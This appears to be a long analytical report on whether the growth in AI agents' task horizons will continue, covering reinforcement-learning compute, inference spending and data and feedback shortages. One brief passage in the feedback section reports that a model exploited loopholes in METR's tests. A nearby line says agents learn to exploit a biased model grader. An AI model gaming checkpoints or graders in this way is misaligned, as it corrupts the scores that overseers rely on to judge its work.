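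RL also helps explain where models improved most. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that gains were striking in areas where answers are easy to verify. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, had risen from about 10% to 25% since the start of that year. Most of the improvement came without larger training runs, which suggests that training methods changed.

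Models remain much weaker at work that a program can't score. In METR's November 2026 tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The RL explanation would predict these results, but they measure ability at only one point in time, so progress on such work could also have sped up, from a lower starting point.

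Some models released before o1 already fall on the faster trend line, which complicates the case that RL steepened the trend. Companies may have used RL on coding tasks before they trained models to reason at length. In mid-2024, forum commenters suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they were guessing from how well it wrote software.

Large increases in RL also steepened the trend only modestly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that much more RL might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt put the doubling time in 2025 at about 135 days, compared with 210 days historically, which means progress was about 50% faster, but without very large jumps.

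In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord infers from benchmark charts that GPT-5 had about 100 times as much RL compute as o1. The horizon doubled about 1.8 times in the eight months between the two models, compared with about 1.1 times under the old trend. If everything behind the old trend continued, the hundredfold increase in RL compute therefore added only about 0.6 doublings.

RL could have contributed as many as 1.8 doublings if the older sources of growth had stopped contributing. Ord thinks pre-training had stopped scaling by then. If he is right, RL partly replaced pre-training as a source of growth instead of adding to it, and comparing the new slope with the old one understates RL's effect.

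### Rival explanations

AI companies were also spending more and competing harder. But OpenAI expected its compute to keep growing at about its historical rate, so extra money would have had to speed up progress mainly in other ways, such as paying for more researchers or training tasks. Some of that spending would have gone into RL anyway.

Better agent software explains even less of the break. METR runs models in its own scaffold, so improvements to commercial coding products don't directly affect its chart. Growth in Epoch AI's mathematics index also sped up, and most mathematics problems need little agent software.

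Training aimed at coding is harder to separate from RL because companies increased both at once. They can also improve coding without RL, for example by adding more software to the pre-training data. But WeirdML, the only measure in Epoch AI's comparison that showed no speed-up, also tests coding, though without outside tools. If models had mainly learned to write better code, their WeirdML scores would probably have risen faster too. Models seem to have improved more at working with tools over many steps, which RL trains directly, but WeirdML's short history makes this weak evidence.

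Larger pre-trained models mostly came too late to start the faster trend. By August 2025, Greenblatt could point to several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, but the trend had steepened more than a year earlier. Larger models may still have kept it steep, because they seem to learn more from the same amount of RL.

### The catch-up argument

RL compute could grow very fast at first because it was such a small part of the total. Suppose RL starts at 1% of the compute used for pre-training and grows tenfold every five months, while pre-training stays the same size:

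| Months | RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 15 | 10 | 11 | 5.5× |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute barely raises total compute, but the third multiplies it by 5.5. After ten months, RL uses as much compute as pre-training, and from then on it can grow only about as fast as the total. Moving compute from pre-training to RL no longer helps much, because RL already uses half the total and can at most double. If pre-training compute also grows fourfold a year, RL takes about 13 months to catch up instead of ten.

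The effect on the trend could be large. RL compute doubles eight times a year if it grows tenfold every five months, but only twice a year if it grows fourfold annually. Suppose RL growth accounts for all of the extra slope since 2024, about 1.6 horizon doublings a year, and each doubling of RL compute keeps adding the same amount. After the catch-up, RL would add 0.4 horizon doublings a year instead of 1.6. The total slope would fall from 3.3 horizon doublings a year to 2.1, and the doubling time would lengthen from 3.6 months to 5.7.

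To estimate when the catch-up would happen, Epoch AI collected what was known in 2025 about RL compute:

| Model | RL compute | Share of the base model's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

DeepSeek-R1 is the most useful comparison, because it scored about as well as o1. Nvidia and Microsoft first trained their models on reasoning that other models had written, so those models needed less RL of their own. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much as DeepSeek-R1's RL.

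If RL compute started at DeepSeek-R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would take about 11 months to catch up with frontier training compute growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI concluded that the fast phase might end within a year, and that progress in reasoning models could then slow. But it noted that better algorithms or training data might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slowed. Progress could also stall earlier if developers ran short of suitable problems.

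### What more RL buys

How much the catch-up matters depends on how much each increase in RL compute improves a model. When OpenAI introduced o1, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Ord compared their slopes and found that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

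At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute. In OpenAI's chart for o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is consistent with this. Ord also found that o3, with ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1 using about a third as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), so ten times as much RL had about the same effect as three times as much reasoning.

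To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used earlier estimates that 100 times as much training is worth about 1,000 times as much inference. A hundredfold increase in pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, would then be worth about a million times as much RL. In November 2025, he estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would multiply total training costs by about a million. He thought developers might be able to afford one or two more tenfold increases, after which RL scaling would no longer be cheap.

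Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read it from a few points on OpenAI's charts and because the returns depend on the training method. RL was still cheap when OpenAI trained o1 and o3, so the company had little reason to make it efficient. Epoch AI cites experiments in which a better method produced more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3. If frontier training improved as much, going from 20% to 80% would take about 100 times as much RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

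Those experiments come from Dhillon, Brandfonbrener and Agarwal (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). It varied many design choices and combined the best ones into a method called ScaleRL. It then fitted the model's score r to the RL compute C with an S-shaped curve:

r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

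Here r₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how quickly it approaches the ceiling. As an example, take a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours:

| RL compute | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 GPU-hours | 25% |
| 10,000 GPU-hours | 50% |
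| 100,000 GPU-hours | 75% |
| 1,000,000 GPU-hours | 79% |

The first three scores lie on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and that line would predict 99% for the fourth. Ord suspects that OpenAI's charts may likewise show the middle of an S-curve. If they do, returns would eventually be worse than even his estimate implies.

Dhillon and colleagues tested whether early scores in a training run predict later ones. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger one for 50,000. For both, a curve extrapolated from the early scores closely matched the later ones. The gains carried over to AIME problems outside the training data.

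Some changes to RL training make it faster, while others raise the ceiling, the level at which performance stops improving. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ScaleRL, reports that model size mattered most. The larger model matched the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute and then surpassed it. Allowing longer answers and training on larger batches both raised the ceiling but slowed early gains. A developer whose RL run levels off therefore has options besides adding compute, such as using a larger pre-trained model.

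The long-run trend in the time horizon could stay steep even if performance levels off in every individual training run. Each curve describes one model, one method and one set of training tasks, and a developer can start a new curve by moving to harder tasks. The experiments are also small by frontier standards. ScaleRL's longest run used fewer GPU-hours than the RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and that stage used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest training runs.

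### Has the slowdown arrived?

Late in 2025, it looked as though the faster trend might have ended, because Claude Opus 4.5's 80% time horizon was no better than those of older models. Early in 2026, some forum posters expected progress to slow that year and to return fully to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. Claude Mythos Preview then reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, and the trend that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026 was still steep, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

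A slope fitted to several years of data changes slowly, so the latest models are a better test of whether the trend has recently slowed. If the doubling time had lengthened to 5.7 months when Opus 4.5 came out with a horizon of 320 minutes, the best model in September 2026 would have had a horizon of about 17 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about 40 hours. But METR's interval for Opus 4.5 extends to 729 minutes, and from that starting point the slower trend would have reached 38 hours. The measurements are therefore evidence against a slowdown that started in late 2025, but they don't rule it out.

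A later slowdown would be even harder to detect. If the doubling time had lengthened from 3.6 to seven months in July 2026, the predicted horizon for September would be 26 hours instead of 32, a difference well within the error of a single measurement.

RL compute has probably stopped growing as fast as it did between o1 and o3. If it grew tenfold every five months from o1's release until November 2026, it would overtake pre-training compute unless it had started at about 0.03% of it or less, even if pre-training compute grew fourfold a year. DeepSeek-R1's RL compute was already about 20% of its pre-training compute. The capability trend has therefore probably continued past the fastest growth in RL compute, so either RL has become more efficient or other causes are now sustaining the trend.

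Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the causes changed over time. METR judged that causes other than AI's help with research probably played a large role in the company's speed-up of late 2025, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's assessment on uncutnews.ch. More or better RL could have been one of those causes. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

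How much training compute now goes to RL is not public. The latest direct hint is a chart xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025, which suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close. In 2026, METR saw Anthropic's internal data on pre-training, RL and training compute, but had to publish its assessment with most of the key evidence redacted.

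The share matters for forecasts because it affects how likely a slowdown still is. If the leading companies reached parity around the end of 2025, the steep trend has already continued for most of a year without the easy growth in RL, so there is less reason to expect a slowdown from this cause. If they reached it only in the summer or autumn of 2026, any slowdown would first appear in the models of 2027.

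## How much of the growth is bought with inference compute?

Reinforcement learning taught models to benefit from long reasoning, which costs money each time they use it. Part of the growth in horizons may therefore come from spending more per task. That part can't continue for long, because few customers will pay an agent far more than a person would charge. By a rough estimate, a hundredfold rise in spending relative to human cost could explain a third to two-thirds of the extra growth since 2024, but nobody has shown that spending rose that much.

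### Four ways to spend more

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an ordinary model would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks. But returns fall quickly. Many studies find that scores rise by a roughly fixed amount each time spending doubles, a pattern METR (2026) calls log-linear. If a doubling adds five points, those points cost an extra $1 on a $1 budget and an extra $500 on a $500 budget.

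On long tasks, extra tool calls usually help more than extra reasoning, because running a test can reveal a mistake that reasoning alone would miss. The UK's AI Security Institute found that success rates on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when agents could use ten million tokens instead of one million (reported in The Decoder, *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*). On a medical benchmark, where agents had no comparable way to check their answers, tokens beyond the standard budget made little difference.

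A third option is to make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a perfect check picks out any success, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, a model's repeated attempts tend to fail on the same tasks. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. For the rest, the table uses a 50% chance of success on each attempt.

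| Attempts | Success if attempts are independent | Success with GPT-5's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 4 | 94% | 65% |
| 8 | over 99% | 67% |

Picking out the correct solutions is also harder than the formula assumes. If 5% of an agent's attempts are correct, and a test wrongly accepts 10% of the failures, only about a third of the accepted solutions are correct. Making more attempts doesn't change that fraction.

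Developers can also run many agents in parallel on different parts of a job, but this mostly saves time, which METR's horizons don't measure. If a fifth of the work has to happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of agents can finish only five times as fast. Parallel work raises success mainly when agents explore different approaches or check each other's results. The supply of chips limits how many agents can run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on leading models, or fewer if each agent needed more compute.

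In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods at AISI. They gave six models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, between ten and a thousand times the usual budgets, and let them submit up to 999 answers. When the record of a run grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

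Resubmitting answers improved results on every benchmark. Splitting the budget among parallel attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks where an agent changes files or programs as it goes, which are more like METR's tasks. Telling models whether they were right helped most on a benchmark of difficult academic questions and one of software repairs. Outside a test, an agent rarely gets perfect feedback on its answers, so those gains overstate how much the same budget would help on ordinary work.

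### Two tenfold steps

AISI's software results allow a rough estimate of how much a larger inference budget lengthens the horizon. On a success curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, halving the task length doubles the odds of success, so multiplying the odds by some factor multiplies the horizon by the same factor. If the 25% gain means 25 percentage points, say from 50% to 75%, the odds and the horizon both triple. If it means a relative gain, from 50% to 62.5%, both grow by a factor of about 1.7.

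Suppose agents start at 1% of what a person would cost for the same task. Spending can then rise tenfold twice before an agent costs as much as the person. If both increases bring the same gain, the horizon grows about three- to ninefold in total. One-off gains would have to total about 25-fold to explain the whole speed-up since 2024, so the two increases could account for a third to two-thirds of it, measured in doublings. This is probably an overestimate, because the second increase usually brings a smaller gain than the first.

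Raising inference spending lengthens the horizon by the same total amount however quickly developers do it, but a faster pace makes the trend look steeper in the meantime. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months while spending relative to human cost rises tenfold a year, from 1% to 100% over two years, and then stops rising. The doubling time then lengthens to 4.6 months if each tenfold increase multiplied the horizon by 1.7, or to about seven months, which matches the old trend, if each tripled it.

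Even in the second case, spending alone doesn't easily explain the whole speed-up, because the fast trend has lasted almost three years. Spending would have had to start at about 0.1% of human cost, not 1%, to keep rising tenfold a year for that long. That is possible, since early agents worked on short tasks and were very cheap.

Once spending reaches the human's cost, growth has to come from better models or cheaper computation. Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. At that pace, an agent with a fixed budget could use about three times as many tokens each year, which would add 0.4 to 0.8 horizon doublings a year on the same assumptions. But that price decline is for a fixed level of performance. New horizon records come from the latest models, which may not get cheaper from one generation to the next.

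Developers can also pay for long inference runs that produce good answers, then train a model on those answers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls this inference during training. If the next model can reach such answers with less reasoning, it performs better at the old price, and extra spending can improve its performance again. Inference spending would then contribute to growth for longer than the two steps allow.

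Spending on inference can also exceed the cost of human labor, because a company may pay more to finish sooner or because it can't hire enough skilled people. TechRadar puts the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents at $2,400, twice what a person earning $150 an hour makes in eight hours. But researchers can run several agents at once, so the figure doesn't show that any single task costs more than paying a person to do it.

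### Does an hour of work get more expensive?

Longer tasks cost more when people do them too, so higher spending on agents doesn't by itself show that developers are buying growth. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord compares the growth of agents' costs with the growth of their time horizons. If both triple each year, agents keep costing the same fraction of what people cost. If costs grow faster, the best agents become less competitive with people, and METR's trend partly reflects what Ord calls "more and more lavish expenditure on compute". According to the summary in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he finds that costs may be growing faster than task lengths.

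Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that it is easy to confuse using more compute because tasks are larger with using more to improve performance on the same task. Up to a point, an agent's costs grow in proportion to the length of the task, as a person's do. Beyond that point, each further improvement takes more compute than the last. Better models can keep costs proportional on longer tasks, which lengthens horizons without raising agents' costs relative to people's. Only the gains that come from raising that relative cost are one-off.

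AISI's data suggest that relative costs rise with task length. AISI recorded the fewest tokens that any agent needed to succeed at each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's summary, one-minute tasks took thousands of tokens, one-hour tasks millions and one-week tasks billions. The table uses the lowest round number in each case, a working week of 40 hours, human pay of $150 an hour and an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens.

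| Human time | Tokens | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Agent's cost relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 thousand | $0.001 | $2.50 | 0.04% |
| 1 hour | 1 million | $1 | $150 | 0.7% |
| 1 week | 1 billion | $1,000 | $6,000 | 17% |

On these numbers, doubling a task's length multiplies the tokens needed by about 3.4. If this held for longer tasks and the price stayed at $1, an agent would cost as much as a person on tasks of around ten weeks. These are imprecise, round numbers, but even if the true range were ten times narrower, each doubling of length would take 2.8 times as many tokens.

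Token counts may exaggerate the rise in cost. If an agent re-reads all its earlier work at every step, taking twice as many steps makes it process about four times as much text, but AI companies usually charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. One simulated cyberattack takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. That minimum is only 1.5 million tokens per human hour, little more than a typical one-hour task takes. AISI warns that the relationship may change as models improve.

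The relationship does show why a test's token budget matters. With a limit of ten million tokens, agents would not have enough for typical tasks longer than about four hours, but GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gained more from the larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget can understate the abilities of new models more than those of old ones.

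A fixed budget would make the horizon trend look too flat. A budget that grows faster than task length would make it steeper, partly because the model would get more compute for each hour the task takes a human. METR doesn't report its horizons at a standard budget relative to human cost, so the published trend doesn't show how much of its slope comes from spending.

### How long the high price lasts

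In a reply to Ord in February 2026, Epoch AI accepted that the newest capabilities can be expensive but argued that they quickly become cheaper. It estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is still a rate of about fivefold a year.

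Inference costs are falling for several reasons. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, better software runs each model more efficiently, and new chips cost less per operation. Models also learn to reason more briefly. Epoch AI is mainly unsure whether the savings carry over to real work, because small models trained by imitation do unusually well on benchmarks but are more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work as general agents at all.

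Ord's concern and Epoch AI's reply can both be right, because they apply to different dates. Suppose a person does a week-long task for $6,000, and the first agent that can do it costs $50,000 per task. The agent would affect METR's chart immediately, but few companies would use it. It would become cheaper than the person after about 11 months if its cost fell tenfold a year, or about 16 months if its cost fell fivefold a year.

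If affordable work trails possible work by a constant delay, both trends have the same slope. The affordable trend is flatter only if each new record starts out more expensive, relative to a person, than the last. If that starting cost doubled every year and prices then fell tenfold a year, the delay would grow by about four months a year, and affordable horizons would grow about 77% as fast as METR's. If prices fell fivefold a year, affordable horizons would grow about 70% as fast. Forecasts of what companies will use AI for should then use a lower slope than forecasts of what it can do at any price.

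### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person does on larger ones. The measure counts the agent's tokens, human labour and computing experiments in dollars, and it scores the size of the improvement instead of whether the agent passes a test.

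The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model to work out that a further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Contestants spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

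Six AI models then worked alone for up to five days, each with up to $10,000 for tokens and computing time. They started from a version of the code that people, with some help from AI, had already improved 78 times. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, as their apparent speed-ups were random variation. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made the code about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively.

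The expenditure horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, so METR recalculated it for three values. Dividing each horizon by the cost of a 1% speed-up gives the speed-up that the agent had reached at that point:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8's horizon | Speed-up reached | GPT-5.5's horizon | Speed-up reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.1% | $160 | 0.2% |
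| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

Each column of the table shows where the returns to more spending fall. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing as its spending rose from $2,300 to $9,400. Opus 4.8's gains had also nearly stopped, though its last value is partly extrapolated because it lies beyond the model's $10,000 budget.

METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but a second agent of the same kind can reach only the same branches, which are now bare. A person climbs more slowly but can keep going. In the contest, GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to settings. The contest's maintainer admired a few of the agents' ideas but called their work "mostly fiddling with knobs". He would have accepted changes worth about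 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's.

The experiment is a limited test of inference spending. Compute for the agents' experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because METR gave agents continuous access to 32 chips, so even a $10,000 run usually included no more than $3,000 of inference. METR thinks a more efficient setup would lower costs but probably wouldn't raise the maximum speed-up. METR also didn't test the newest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that one of them, Claude Opus 5, takes 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 for similar results, according to Anthropic.

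A better model could lengthen the expenditure horizon far more than a bigger budget could, by solving harder problems. The curves for agents and people cross only because agents' returns fall faster. If an agent's returns fell no faster than people's, it could stay ahead at every budget and would have no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this happened across leading AI research, it would meet many definitions of automated AI research and development.

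## Could a shortage of data or feedback flatten the trend?

Developers could run short of text for pre-training, or of tasks with reliable scores for reinforcement learning. Researchers have warned about a text shortage for years, but a feedback shortage is more likely to flatten the trend, because long tasks yield so little feedback. It would probably slow progress on work that programs can't score before it slowed the trend on METR's chart.

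### How much text is left

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text good enough to train on, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, language models would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rough calculation gives a similar date. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model), and a common rule of thumb is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. Training on D tokens then takes

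C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Training on all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 270 times the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest training runs had passed by 2025. With fourfold growth a year, training runs would reach that size in about four years, around 2029.

Compute rises with the square of the text, so when compute grows fourfold each year, the need for text only doubles. The tenfold range in the estimated stock therefore shifts the date by just over three years, and doubling the usable text would postpone it by one year. Developers often use more text per parameter than the rule suggests, since smaller models are cheaper to run. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses about three times as much text, and the stock runs out more than a year and a half sooner.

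Earlier forecasts predicted too early a date for data running out. In *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expected developers to run out of high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality language data between 2030 and 2050.

Even if the text ran out, models could keep improving for a while. Part of a model's prediction error shrinks as the model gets larger, and part shrinks as it sees more text. Larger models could still reduce the first part without new text. If the two parts were equal when the text ran out, extra compute spent on larger models could remove up to half of the remaining avoidable error.

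### Stretching the supply

Developers can buy text that isn't public. The Star's *AI ‘gold rush’ for chatbot training data could run out* (June 2024) reported that companies such as OpenAI and Google were racing to secure high-quality data and sometimes paying for it. Developers can also train on the same text several times, but the 300 trillion figure already allows for this.

Synthetic data, text that models write for training other models, has no fixed limit, but it can lose rare information. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model writes 10,000 new documents with facts at the same frequencies, there is a 37% chance that none contains that fact. A later model trained only on those documents would never see it. Mixing in the original text prevents this but adds no new information.

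Checking synthetic text can add information that the model didn't reliably have before. For example, a model can attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and a program can keep only the correct solutions. This works best where answers are easy to check, so synthetic data partly replaces a shortage of text with a shortage of reliable scoring.

Little evidence suggests that a shortage of text is slowing the trend now. Horizons grew faster after 2024 even though, in Ord's view, pre-training had stopped scaling. METR found no sign that data would seriously slow Anthropic in the year to October 2027, but Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

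According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has published a record of how its pre-training perplexity has improved over time. The improvement is weak evidence about the supply of text, because larger models and better algorithms also make predictions more accurate.

### The cost of environments

Reinforcement learning needs environments as well as tasks. An environment is a contained computer system with the files and tools a task requires, and usually a program that scores the result. A coding environment might hold a copy of a company's software, a description of a bug and hidden tests.

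METR's test tasks are built in much the same way. METR (2026) says that any task a program can grade can also serve as an RL environment, and that AI companies train heavily on such tasks. To avoid overstating models' real-world ability, METR would have to build more realistic environments than the companies do, which it says is hard. The supply of environments therefore affects both how fast models improve and how well their test scores reflect their ability to do other work.

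Environments for long tasks could become expensive quickly. If a 40-hour task takes a skilled person 80 hours to build and test, at $150 an hour, 10,000 such tasks would cost $120 million and keep 400 people busy for a year. A large AI company could afford that, since OpenAI was already spending about $13 billion a year on compute in mid-2025.

But if horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the model would soon pass most of those tasks and learn little from them. If building time rises in proportion to task length, replacing them with tasks at the new horizon would cost $1.2 billion after one year and $12 billion after two. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, as they used to, the cost after two years would be about $1.3 billion.

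AI could lower these costs by building the environments itself, but it can't yet do so reliably. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building training and evaluation environments, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

### Why long tasks teach so little

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in one fair coin toss. Forty hours of work can therefore yield up to 40 bits when spent on one-hour attempts, but at most one bit when spent on a single forty-hour attempt.

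The actual amount also depends on how predictable the result is. If an agent passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is one bit when p is 50% and close to zero when the agent almost always passes or almost always fails. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The agent's odds of success double each time the task length halves, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did.

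| Human time for the task | Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Bits per hour of human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 hours | 89% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10 hours | 80% | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| 160 hours | 20% | 0.72 | 0.005 |

This agent gets about a seventh as much feedback per hour from forty-hour tasks as from typical one-hour tasks. Based on task length alone, it would get a fortieth as much, but it already passes nearly all the short tasks, so each one gives it less feedback. To get the full benefit of short tasks, a developer has to find ones that are short for people but still hard for the agent.

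Long tasks look worse when measured by compute. Based on AISI's token counts, a result on a week-long task takes about a thousand times as much compute as one on a one-hour task.

Very hard tasks often provide no training signal. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails, because no attempt scores above the group's average. With eight attempts per task, all eight fail in about one group in six when the agent's success rate is 20%, two in three when it is 5%, and more than nine in ten when it is 1%.

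Even a group with both successful and failed attempts gives little information about which steps mattered. An agent may take thousands of steps on a week-long task, and GRPO reinforces the poor steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones. The resulting errors average out over many attempts, but developers can run fewer attempts on long tasks.

The problem gets worse as the trend gets steeper. If RL compute grows fourfold a year and the compute needed per attempt rises in proportion to task length, a seven-month doubling time lets developers make about 20% more attempts at horizon-length tasks each year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, they can make 60% fewer each year. If the compute needed per attempt rises as quickly as AISI's token counts imply, the number of attempts falls about 15-fold a year, though better models may need fewer tokens.

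### Getting more feedback from each attempt

Developers can get more feedback from a long task by scoring its parts separately. Forty pass/fail checkpoints in a forty-hour task could provide up to 40 bits, and would also show roughly where an attempt went wrong. A more detailed score for the final result helps less, because a score with 16 distinguishable levels carries at most four bits.

Checkpoints work best when a developer knows in advance what the intermediate results should look like, but in research, a good first week may consist of showing that the original plan was wrong. Each checkpoint also gives the agent something else to exploit, and GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour in METR's tests shows that models find such loopholes.

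Another option is to have a model grade the work. A model grader can judge writing or a research plan, and it can explain its verdict. But errors quickly reduce the value of a pass-or-fail verdict. If the right verdict is equally likely to be pass or fail, and the grader makes random mistakes at the same rate in both cases, a verdict carries this much information:

| Grader's error rate | Bits per verdict |
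|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.12 |

More verdicts from a grader can make up for its random mistakes, but not for a consistent bias, such as a preference for long and confident answers. An agent trained against that grader will learn to produce what the bias favors.

People can grade long tasks too, and the cost can be small compared with the cost of compute. If a week-long attempt uses $1,000 of compute and an expert reviews it for an hour at $150, grading adds 15% to the cost. A million such reviews would take 500 people a year of full-time work. But an hour may not be enough to find the mistakes. TechRadar reports that at OpenAI, tasks that agents appear to have completed can still contain errors that take people substantial work to fix.

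Training on short tasks may also improve performance on long ones. Under the constant-error model, an agent that halves its error rate on one-hour tasks doubles its horizon without attempting a week-long task. But some skills are rarely needed in one-hour tasks, such as remembering why the team rejected a design two weeks earlier. If those skills become the main limit, further training on short tasks will lengthen horizons less and less.

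Horizons have reached a working week without an obvious slowdown, which suggests that developers have found ways around the shortage so far. But AI companies don't publish how long their training tasks are, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from training on long tasks and how much carried over from short ones.

### METR's judgement-heavy tasks

Two of METR's tests from November 2026 are directly relevant to this problem. One involves designing AI evaluations, which is similar to designing an RL environment, and the other involves scoring philosophical arguments, which is much like grading work that has no answer key.

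Models did poorly on both tests, and METR's staff found none of the evaluation designs useful. But according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

A rating above the bar seems inconsistent with a finding that no design was useful, unless the bar was lower than usefulness. The change in the ratings over the year is therefore more informative than their level. It suggests that models are improving at work that is hard to score automatically, although two verbal ratings can't be converted into a doubling time.

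Matt Putz, who worked on the update with Kinniment and colleagues, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the models' results, but he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

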